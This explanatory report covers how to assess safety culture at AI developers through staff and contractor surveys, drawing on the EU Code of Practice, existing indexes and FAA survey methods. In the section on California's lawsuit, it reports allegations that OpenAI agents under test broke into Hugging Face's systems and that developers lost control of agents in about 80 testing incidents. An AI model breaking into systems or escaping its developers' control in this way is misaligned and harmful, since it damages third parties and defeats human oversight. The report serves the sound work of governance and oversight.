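# Independent safety-culture assessments at AI developers: surveying staff and contractors

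## What a safety-culture assessment is and why AI developers face calls for one

A safety-culture assessment is meant to find out how an organisation treats risk in practice: whether the people who work there notice dangers, feel able to raise them, and see action when they do. The usual tool is a survey, supplemented by interviews, document review and observation. Nuclear operators, oil companies and airlines have long experience of such assessments, and bank supervisors adopted the idea after the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers, meaning companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, have very little experience of them. Assessors today therefore have to borrow most of their method from those older industries, and it is unclear how much of it applies to young, fast-growing software companies.

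### Culture and climate

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters. Under the definition the group published in 1991, an organisation has a safety culture when its own characteristics and the attitudes of its people ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. People now use the term more loosely, usually to mean the shared habits, beliefs and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice, so every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. Both meanings cover the organisation as well as the individual, so a plant full of conscientious operators can still have a poor safety culture if its managers promote whoever keeps output up.

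Safety climate is narrower: it is what people say about safety at work at one moment, and it is the part of safety culture that a survey can capture. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the concept in a 1980 paper, for which he gave a questionnaire to production workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another, and the companies with better scores tended to be the ones whose safety programmes inspectors judged more effective. That is a good reason to bother with surveys at all, since the answers had some connection with what a trained outsider found. (It is also a result about factories, where a worker can see that the guard is missing from the machine.)

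Much of the danger at an AI developer is harder for staff to see in their daily work. Suppose an engineer says she would feel comfortable delaying a launch over a failed test. The assessor learns how she expects her manager to react, and if 200 colleagues answer the same way, the assessor learns something about the company. But the assessor doesn't learn whether the test was any good. Staff also can't report a risk that nobody has noticed. A team that has never looked for holes in its testing environment will honestly say it has no worries about it. A reassuring score could therefore come from good control of risk or from ignorance of it, and an assessor can't tell which from the survey alone. Interviews can help, as can records of how many concerns came in, what managers did about them and how long it took.

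The same staff may also answer differently in the week after a security breach or the week before a share sale than in a quiet month, even if their habits haven't changed.

### Who takes part

Four parties have a stake in any assessment. The developer is the company under examination. The assessor designs the assessment, collects the answers and reports the result. The respondents are the employees, contractors or outside organisations that answer the questions. The readers are whoever relies on the result: the developer's board, a regulator, investors, the public, and the respondents themselves, who have an interest in learning whether their colleagues share their worries. These parties want different things. A regulator wants candid answers, but a respondent may have good reasons not to give them, and a developer whose result will be published has reasons to prefer mild questions.

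In a self-assessment, the developer runs or controls the work. In an independent assessment, it does not control the questions, the choice of respondents, the analysis or the publication. A survey sent out by a consultancy is still a self-assessment if the developer's personnel department has edited the questionnaire and the developer decides whether anyone outside reads the result. A company can learn a lot about its own weak spots this way, but the result can mislead outsiders who take it as assurance, because they cannot tell whether a good result reflects a healthy company or a well-chosen set of questions. Many real cases will fall between the two types, and then an assessor should report who controlled each decision.

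The word "contractor" covers people in very different positions. Some are individuals who work for the developer directly or through an agency. They include data annotators, who write and rate the examples a model learns from, and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave before its release. Others are employees of a supplier firm that assigns them to the developer's work. The supplier pays and manages them, and often provides their confidentiality agreement. Some of them may never have spoken to anyone at the developer.

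A partner organisation is an outside body that works with the developer under an agreement, such as the supplier firm or a model evaluator, which tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that give four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An annotator who fills in a questionnaire answers for herself, but someone who fills it in on behalf of METR answers for the organisation, perhaps after its director has read the draft. An assessor who counts that answer as one more staff response confuses an organisation's view with an individual's.

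### The European Code of Practice

Only one current source of pressure on developers to examine their culture mentions staff surveys, and it is European. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because of what it calls systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Under Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security Chapter, companies that sign commit to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them.

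The Code gives seven example indicators. The fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's Framework, the document that describes how it assesses and limits those risks. An assessor could also use a survey for the other six, though rarely on its own. The left-hand column of the table below paraphrases the Code, and the other two columns are inference.

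| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | What a survey could add | What needs another source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, e.g. by explaining the Framework to staff | Whether staff remember the message and believe it | What leaders wrote, and what they then decided |
| People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Whether they think a challenge is safe | Minutes of launch decisions |
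| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | What staff think earns a promotion | Bonus rules, reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys give good results on concerns, channels and the Framework | The indicator itself | Response rates and method |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Whether people who reported something saw a result | The log of reports and responses |
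| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and keeps it easy to find | Whether workers know of it | The policy and the dates of the notices |
| The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | How far people fear retaliation | Personnel and legal records |

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it has indirect legal force. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act, and the Commission has announced that its enforcement for signatories will concentrate on whether they adhere to it. Adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues state. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue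 fines, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which contains Measure 8.3, and Meta signed nothing. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

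On a plain reading, a signatory does not have to survey its staff. It undertakes to promote a healthy risk culture, and the indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a company could rely on its reporting logs instead. For a company that does run a survey, Measure 8.3 sets no minimum response rate, no passing score and no duty to publish. It also doesn't require an outsider to run the survey. Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" as a person or body with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and free from its control in reaching conclusions, but they don't use the phrase in Measure 8.3, so a self-assessment would count.

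It is also unclear whose answers matter. The survey indicator refers to "staff", the whistleblower indicator to "workers", and the glossary has no entry for "staff". A company could read that as permission to leave its contractors out.

The European Commission's official guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), is a legal analysis of the whole commitment to which Measure 8.3 belongs. It covers culture in less depth than Measure 8.1, which concerns who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk, on the ground that Measure 8.1 most needs clarification. Outside groups have begun to use Measure 8.3 as a standard for judging developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, places the measure's text under "Culture" in its comparison of how developers govern risk.

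### California's lawsuit and Robinson's essay

In the United States, the pressure comes from accusations. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed the attack on a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In the passages of the complaint included in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges deficient safety procedures, disregard for public safety, testing without oversight of a product known to be dangerous, and misleading statements to consumers and the public.

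No court has ruled on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. The legal claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, so a court could decide both without deciding what OpenAI's culture is like. Bonta also cited 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that these are cases in which, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. The count is difficult to interpret as evidence about culture, because a company that looks hard for such events will find more of them than one that doesn't.

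OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that followed the incident, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

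David Robinson makes a related charge in an essay for The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He resigned in the autumn of 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its preparedness framework (the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

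Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems, and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argues that this habit comes from the temperament of people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. In a passage that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reproduces, he says it begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". That approach is tolerable while mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. He thinks this is no longer true, because an irreversible loss of control over an AI system would do far more harm than any single reactor meltdown. He therefore wants developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In People Matters' account of the essay, he argues that new rules or laws won't be enough and that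 "we need to talk about culture".

OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That may well be true, but it doesn't quite address the concern. A company can hold back a model while many of its engineers keep quiet about their doubts, or overrule engineers who speak up freely in order to meet a launch schedule.

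Robinson's view should count for quite a lot on the matters he handled, since he led the safety reports and saw at close range how much time the company gave them. It should count for less as evidence of what several thousand colleagues think, because people who resign over safety may differ from those who stay. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he left feeling he ought to have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Others may have reached the same view and kept their jobs, or may think he is wrong, and press statements from a litigant, a defendant and a man who has resigned cannot show which.

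A well-run survey could settle part of it, though Robinson did not ask for one. The two changes he wants are more use of safety expertise from other fields and new science on controlling models that act unwatched. Nuclear operators and airlines survey their staff, so proposing a survey is a short step from his call to borrow from those industries, but it is an inference from his argument.

### A fictional developer

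A hypothetical example makes the arithmetic of such a survey easier to follow. The developer in this example has 3,000 employees, 300 of whom are managers, and 1,000 contractors.

The developer then has 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors, or 4,000 people in total. A tenth of the employees are managers, and the other 2,700 manage nobody. If the developer reads "staff" in Measure 8.3 as employees only, its survey can reach at most 3,000 of the 4,000 people.

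## What has been measured at AI developers so far

Outsiders have mostly studied safety culture at AI developers by questioning the companies or reading their policies. Surveys of the people who work there are harder to find, and one that drew press coverage in October 2026 came from a public relations agency.

### The Movchan Agency survey

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% of all respondents had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting (gradually gaining ownership of promised shares). If Movchan asked only the silent 82% for their reasons, each reason applies to about a third of the whole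 sample.

The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, although the article's headline is that 82% stay quiet on safety. The 82% would include a salesperson who let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a meeting as well as an engineer who kept quiet about a dangerous ability in a new model, so it doesn't show how many people kept quiet about safety specifically.

It is also unclear how many people answered, how Movchan found them, how it checked that they worked in AI, and who employs them. The number of respondents matters less than how they were selected. If they were picked at random, a result of 82% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points with 100 people and about 2.4 with 1,000. Those margins don't apply if respondents volunteered because the subject already bothered them. Another result gives a faint hint of this, since 72% said they would support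 a memorandum to pause AI capability. Most people in the industry may hold that view, or worried people may have been more willing to fill in the form.

The label "AI workers" could cover a researcher at OpenAI or someone at a start-up that builds an app on another company's model. Movchan pitches start-up founders to journalists, and its clients include RiseGuide, which makes a self-improvement app, and Joi AI, which sells AI-generated romantic partners, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). If Movchan recruited through its clients and contacts, it mostly heard from people at small companies like these, where a safety concern is unlikely to involve loss of control over an advanced model.

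Movchan published the study on its own blog and presumably paid for it. The agency makes its money by getting stories into the press, and a finding that most staff speak up freely would have made a much weaker story. It therefore had a commercial interest in the result, though a different one from the developer's.

A more serious doubt is whether the respondents exist. In the summer of 2026, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism that the agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, had been writing to reporters under the names of invented publicists. Movchan confirmed that 15 of the names were fabricated, according to PRSA, and clients said they had not known. She called the practice a temporary fix after trouble with the agency's email domain, but journalists then found such pitches from 2025 in their inboxes, according to Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team,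 it's a problem* (2026). She also said it would not happen again.

The agency's word is not enough to establish that the respondents were real people with jobs in AI, though none of this proves that Movchan made up any answers. The survey is almost worthless as evidence about leading developers. An assessor can still reuse its two answer options about blacklisting and lost equity, because they are plausible reasons for silence in an industry with few large employers and valuable shares.

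### The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much more careful and covers the relevant companies. It assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered public material up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire of 34 questions, of which 16 are about whistleblowing policies, 6 about external testing before release, 3 about internal deployment, and 9 about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Seven outside experts then graded each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. Respondents are easy to verify because each is a named company.

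The difficulty is that a company fills in the form. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) includes a question from an earlier round about whether the company completed external safety tests before broad internal deployment of a model, after it, or completed only certain tests beforehand. The next question is about the level of safety testing "your company" requires for such deployment. Someone at the company can look up both answers. Answers to the timing question ranged from "before" to "after", so at least one developer was willing to give the less flattering answer.

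The policy officer who completes the questionnaire can't look up whether colleagues are afraid to raise concerns. Suppose that 1,200 of the fictional developer's 3,000 employees would hesitate to tell a manager about a failed test. The officer may not know this, because people who are afraid to raise a concern with their own manager are unlikely to mention it to the policy department. The officer can still honestly and correctly report that the company has a reporting channel, a written ban on retaliation and annual training.

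Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. Their results are in the table, with scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for governance and accountability | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
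| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Every company that answered the questionnaire has a higher overall score than every company that did not, although Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them. Answering also gives the graders evidence they would otherwise lack, so a company's score may rise without any difference in practice. The institute also counts engagement with the questionnaire as one of its 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's score. The table can't separate these effects. Z.ai answered and still received an F for governance.

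The index comes closest to measuring culture in an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". Two other indicators cover whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and how good that policy is. Meta's case shows why the Future of Life Institute was right to assess policy and practice separately, because a questionnaire about the policy alone would have missed the problems in practice. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute says that Meta undercut it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute therefore tells Meta to bring its culture into line with its policy.

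But a track record includes only the disputes that outsiders have heard about. A developer may have no public disputes because its managers fix problems early, or because its staff are too frightened to complain. An assessor should therefore treat a bad record as a reason to look harder, and a clean record as very weak evidence of a good safety culture.

The institute that does the grading also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is endorsement of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could reasonably object that this indicator measures agreement with a political position. The objection is weaker for the whistleblowing indicators, which rely mostly on policies and documented events that a sceptic can check.

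### SaferAI's scores for published frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, does not need answers from the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Readers can use the quotations to challenge a score, which readers of most surveys cannot do.

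The overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

Risk culture is one of six topics under risk governance, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median governance score is 20%, and the best practices combined would give 75%. The 20% is not a score for culture, because gaps in formal structure lower it considerably. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is also zero. A company could lack internal audit involvement and a risk officer and still have engineers who argue openly about launches.

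The larger problem is that Stelling and colleagues rate companies' written commitments. They acknowledge that these may not reflect actual practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. If a framework contains a promise that staff can raise concerns without fear, the scorers can count the promise, but they can't tell from the document whether anyone at the company believes it.

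Scores can also understate a developer's safety practices. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer at a well-run developer might therefore remove promises that the company keeps, which would lower its score without changing how anyone behaves.

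An assessor can best use such a document as a source of questions. If the framework gives named people the power to stop a launch, the assessor can use a survey to find out whether engineers know who those people are and expect them to use that power. If most staff have never heard of the arrangement, the assessor has found a gap between the document and practice that reading the document could not reveal.

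### The Gladstone report and GovAI's expert survey

Researchers have also consulted people who work at AI developers. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that had written a report on AI risk for the US government, claimed that workers at some of the leading companies had significant concerns about the safety of their own work, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). One of the report's co-authors told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

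The co-author's impression suggests that some people inside the companies were worried well before the incidents and resignations of 2026, but without a count it doesn't show how many. People who agree to speak to outside researchers about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. Concern about risk is also compatible with a healthy culture. Researchers could form much the same impression of a developer where everyone discusses the dangers openly and managers act on what they hear as of one where staff whisper about them. To tell the two apart, an assessor has to ask what people did about their concerns and what happened next.

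A survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was better reported, though it covered a different subject. According to *New Survey*, GovAI invited 92 experts from AI laboratories, academia and civil society and received 51 responses (55.4%). It asked participants how far they agreed with 50 statements about what laboratories should do, with five levels of agreement and an "I don't know" option. GovAI published the full statements and the names of the 33 participants who gave permission. Because the number invited is known, readers can work out how much the missing answers might matter. For example, if 46 of the 51 agreed with a statement, that would be 90% of respondents, but only 50% of those invited if the other 41 all disagreed.

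GovAI chose its 92 experts in advance, so it knew that they were real and where they worked. The Movchan figures are so hard to trust because they lack that assurance. But an invitation list also means that the organiser knows exactly whom it asked, which would worry a junior engineer far more than a professor giving a view on good practice.

GovAI's results are about norms and don't measure culture, because people can agree that laboratories should do something whether or not laboratories do it. The results also combine responses from people inside and outside the industry. Neither GovAI's results nor the survey run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which does not compare or rank companies, provides a figure for any one developer.

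These sources barely cover contractors. GovAI invited leading experts, a group unlikely to include data annotators. The Future of Life Institute gets information from the company, and SaferAI reviews the company's documents. Movchan's "AI workers" might include some contractors, but a single percentage for all respondents would not show how contractors' answers differed. A first survey of a developer's contractors will therefore have very little to be compared with, so the assessor should plan to compare groups within the developer instead.

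### When a developer polls its own staff

Developers have begun to use staff opinion as safety evidence. In system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic has cited polls of its staff on whether the model could do a researcher's work. This matters because a developer's safety framework may require stronger safeguards once a model can automate research. The polls cover the capabilities of a model that respondents use every day, but not whether respondents feel free to delay its release.

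Researchers who have spent weeks with a model are worth consulting because they know how often it loses track of a long project or misunderstands what the team is trying to do. A benchmark may miss this because someone wrote its tasks in advance. Few people have this knowledge, and the developer employs nearly all of them. A small internal group may therefore be the best one to ask, and an outside assessor who replaced it with a large random sample would get worse information about the model.

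Even so, the respondents have a stake in the answer. If the fictional developer asks 20 of its researchers whether a new model could replace a junior colleague, a "yes" may lead to extra safeguards and a later launch. All 20 may hold shares whose value depends on that launch. A researcher with doubts could answer "not yet" because it seems safer for her, especially if her manager will see who said what. The reliability of a capability poll therefore depends partly on the developer's culture, which the poll doesn't measure.

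With so few respondents, how the developer handles each answer matters. If 2 of the 20 answer "yes", the result is 10%. If the developer then explains to those two what it meant by "replace", and one of them changes his answer, the result falls to 5%. He may well have misread the question, and the conversation may have been honest, but some of the other 18 may have misread it in the opposite direction, and the developer did not go back to them. Following up only the answers that point towards a threshold can reduce the number of such answers but never increase it.

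The developer could easily fix this by explaining the term to everyone before they answer, or by asking all 20 people the same follow-up questions and publishing the figures from before and after. It should also state how it picked the 20, since heavy users of a model may rate it more highly than colleagues who tried it and gave up. When a threshold could trigger costly safeguards, the conversations should ideally be conducted by someone who owns no shares in the company.

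Culture surveys can use questions as specific as the ones in these polls. "Could this model do a junior researcher's job within three months?" has a definite subject and a time limit, and the answers can turn out to be wrong. Many questions about culture are far vaguer. An item such as "Did you hold back a concern about a model's safety in the past six months?" would come closer to that standard.

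### Counting safety staff and signatures

Outsiders without access to a developer's employees sometimes rely on measures such as the size of its safety team. The absence of a team can be informative. The Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a developer with nobody assigned to safety has presumably not made it a priority. When a team does exist, its size is much harder to interpret. Job titles vary between companies, so one developer's "safety researcher" may do the same work as another's "evaluation engineer", and counts based on public profiles miss people who don't have one. A developer might also employ many safety researchers but ignore their advice when launching products.

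Open letters are a more direct sign of what staff think, since each signatory has chosen to put a view on record. Signing publicly is also riskier than answering an anonymous survey, so the people who sign probably mean it, but the risk deters others. If 150 of the fictional developer's 3,000 employees sign a letter calling for slower development, at least 5% were willing to say so under their own names. The other 2,850 may disagree, agree but fear for their shares, dislike the wording, or never have seen the letter. An anonymous survey that put the letter's main demand to all 3,000 employees could find support anywhere from 5% to well over half, and the number of signatures doesn't indicate where in that range it would fall.

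## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

There seems to be no tested questionnaire made for AI developers. The best-documented model from an older industry comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A 2020 law requires the FAA to assess the safety culture of its aviation safety employees every year through 2031. FAA researchers published how they built their survey, with every item (a single question or statement) in an appendix.

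### How the FAA built its survey

Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey*, began by choosing the dimensions, or separate aspects, of safety culture to score. They took ten from a model published by the International Atomic Energy Agency: leader responsibility, individual responsibility for safety, communication, a questioning attitude, decision-making, work planning, respect among colleagues, learning, finding and fixing problems, and being able to raise concerns without fear.

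They then gathered 13 existing questionnaires from regulators and other public bodies, which gave them over 700 items. Four researchers sorted these by dimension and threw out the ones that fitted none, which left about 300. A separate group of specialists with doctorates rated from 0 to 100 how well each item measured what it was supposed to measure. Removing items that averaged below 70 left 146. Representatives of the FAA's own units then rated from 0 to 10 whether employees in their unit could understand and answer each item. Removing items rated below 7 left 75.

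That last step removed about half of what the specialists had approved. An expert can write an item that captures a concept perfectly and that an inspector in a field office has no way of answering. (The FAA's representatives came from an internal network on safety culture, so they probably understood the vocabulary better than their colleagues did. An assessor at an AI developer should try the items on people with no interest in the subject, including some data annotators, for whom a word like "release" may mean very little.)

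The FAA sent the survey to 7,734 employees in one large division and kept 2,879 sets of answers, or 37.2%. We don't know how the others would have answered. To keep the survey short, the FAA gave each person only two randomly chosen items per dimension, plus some questions about their job and the survey itself. The median respondent finished in 7.6 minutes.

Because items were selected at random to keep the survey short, each of the 12 leader responsibility items reached only about 480 of the 2,879 respondents, and only about 44 people answered any particular pair. Worthington and colleagues therefore could not check statistically whether the items belonged together, and they strongly recommend giving everyone the full set next time. (For a separate survey of aircraft maintenance staff, the FAA did gather initial validation evidence, from 987 participants in five organisations.) Random selection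 would work even worse for a developer that wants results by team, because in a team of 12 each leadership item would get about two answers. A shorter questionnaire that everyone answers in full is more useful for that purpose.

Some dimensions were also hard to answer. On some organisational processes, such as how the FAA resolves reported problems, more than a fifth of the answers were neutral, more than a tenth were "NA/Don't know", or both. Worthington and colleagues suggest that the items may not have applied to these respondents, or that respondents were reluctant to answer truthfully. The two explanations require opposite responses, but the FAA couldn't tell them apart because its survey combined "not applicable" and "don't know" in one answer option. An assessor should offer "this doesn't apply to my work", "I don't know" and "I'd rather not say" as separate options.

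It's also worth reporting how many people chose each option. The FAA advises leaving "NA/Don't know" out of the averages, which is reasonable, but if a third of engineers don't know whether anyone investigates safety reports, the averages alone would not show that finding.

Worthington and colleagues recommend testing the survey on, for example, 10% of respondents before launch. At the fictional developer, which has 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors, that would be 400 people. The trial shows whether people understand the items, how long they need and whether the data arrive in usable form.

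### Six items for an AI developer

An AI developer needs only five dimensions, rather than the FAA's ten, to cover most of what outsiders worry about: management commitment, speaking up, response to reports, pressure to ship, and learning from incidents. Pressure deserves its own dimension because a company racing its rivals to release a model has much stronger reasons to cut corners than a regulator does. The FAA covers pressure partly under decision-making and partly in an optional module, which may be enough for a regulator.

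Nearly all the FAA's items are opinion items, in which respondents say how much they agree with a general statement. The table shows six of them beside event items, which are about something that either happened or didn't. The event items were drafted for this report as examples, and each begins with "In the past six months".

| Dimension | Opinion item from the FAA survey | Event item for an AI developer |
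|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | "Leaders place safety before production." | Did a manager postpone or limit a release because of a safety concern? |
| Management commitment | "Leaders adequately communicate the reasons for decisions." | Did a manager overrule a safety recommendation of yours without explaining why? |
| Speaking up | "Individuals feel free to ask questions about any issue." | Did you decide not to raise a concern about a model's safety? |
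| Response to reports | "Reported safety issues are investigated thoroughly." | Did you report a safety concern and hear nothing back within a month? |
| Pressure to ship | "Deadlines appropriately match the level of effort required to complete tasks." | Did anyone cut short a test that you thought necessary? |
| Learning from incidents | "[Organization] openly shares lessons learned." | Did a safety problem come back after someone had marked it as fixed? |

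The advantage of event items is that they are harder to answer loyally. Take the statement "safety comes first here". An engineer who likes her company and owns its shares can agree with it without lying. She can think of a manager who means well, or of a rival that is worse, or decide that "first" is a figure of speech. Now suppose that someone stopped her red-team test two days early in May. If the assessor asks whether anyone cut short a test she thought necessary, "no" is false, and she knows it. She may still say it. But a generous opinion costs her conscience very little, and a plain lie presumably costs more. (That is an argument from how people tend to behave. Nobody seems to have tested it at an AI developer.)

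Aviation also has questions of this type, though mostly for interviews. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, advises interviewers assessing civil aviation authorities to ask both managers and staff whether staff have had to deviate from procedures. Both have to give examples. An interviewee who wants to protect the organisation then has to deny that anyone ever broke a procedure, which few people would believe.

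One drawback of event items is that many respondents will have had no chance to see the event. Suppose that 500 of the fictional developer's 3,000 employees run safety tests or depend on them, and 100 of those 500 say that someone cut a test short. That is 3.3% of all employees but 20% of those who could have noticed. A developer would prefer to publish the smaller figure, which makes the problem sound trivial. The assessor should first ask whether respondents worked with such tests, and report the result for those who did.

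One hundred "yes" answers don't necessarily mean that 100 tests were shortened, because they could all come from three hurried launches with large teams. Some people will misremember whether something happened in March or the previous autumn. The phrase "a test you thought necessary" also leaves room for judgement, and an engineer can be wrong about whether a test is necessary. The item could also work against its own purpose, because an honest "yes" describes a specific incident and, in a small team, may identify the person who gave it. Someone who is frightened may find it easier to criticise the culture in general than to report one event.

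A good questionnaire should include both opinion and factual questions. Opinion questions suit topics where respondents can say what they expect but may have no event to report, such as how a manager would react to bad news. Questions that test knowledge, such as who can stop a launch, are also useful because the assessor can count the correct answers.

### What alpha and r_wg can tell an assessor

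Suppose the assessor has written five opinion items on speaking up, each with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and wants to average them into one score. That makes sense only if people who agree with one of them tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, it is

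alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With five items and an average correlation of 0.4 between them, alpha is 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.7, so this set would pass. With only two items per person, as in the FAA survey, the same correlation gives 0.57. That is too low for judging one respondent with much confidence, although an average over several hundred people would still be fairly steady.

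An alpha of 0.77 means that the five answers move together, but it doesn't prove that the questions measure speaking up. Alpha would be just as high if all five measured whether people like their manager. It also rises with the number of items. Ten items with the same average correlation of 0.4 give 0.87, so an assessor can raise the figure by adding paraphrases. Worse, bias can raise alpha by making the answers correlate, as when loyal employees push every answer up a little and disaffected ones push every answer down.

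Alpha is the wrong statistic for event items because there is no reason to expect the answers to correlate. A developer may, for example, cut tests short and yet answer every report within a week. A low alpha therefore wouldn't count against the items, and it is better to report each event separately, as a percentage.

Then there is the question of whether a team's average describes the team. Here the common measure is r_wg, which compares how much the answers vary with how much they would vary if everyone ticked boxes at random:

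r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

On a scale with five options, random answers have a variance of (5² − 1) / 12, which is 2. Suppose a team of 11 engineers responds to "I could delay a launch over a failed test" with four 3s, three 4s and four 5s. The mean is 4 and the variance is 0.8, so r_wg is 1 − 0.8 / 2 = 0.6, meaning the answers vary 60% less than random ones would. The customary cut-off is 0.7, so the team doesn't agree quite enough to call the mean of 4 a shared view.

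The cut-off is only a convention, and the 0.6 depends heavily on how random answering is defined. People with no real opinion rarely tick "strongly disagree" about their own employer. If they picked at random among only the top four options, the variance of random answers would be 1.25 and the same team's r_wg would be 0.36.

Perfect agreement doesn't show that the answers are true. Eleven engineers who all tick 5 have an r_wg of 1, whether they are too frightened to report a danger or contented and unaware of it. But low agreement may be the most interesting thing in the data. If six members of the team answer 5 and five answer 1, the mean is about 3.2, which looks like mild indifference even though nearly half the team thinks it couldn't delay a launch at all. Averages alone don't show this split, so the report should include the spread of answers wherever the group is large enough to show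 it safely.

### Safety climate and accidents

A questionnaire can pass all these checks and still have no connection with safety. Researchers have tested the connection mostly in industries where injuries are frequent enough to count. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues found that, of the factors they compared, a work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. This supports using surveys and analysing the results by group.

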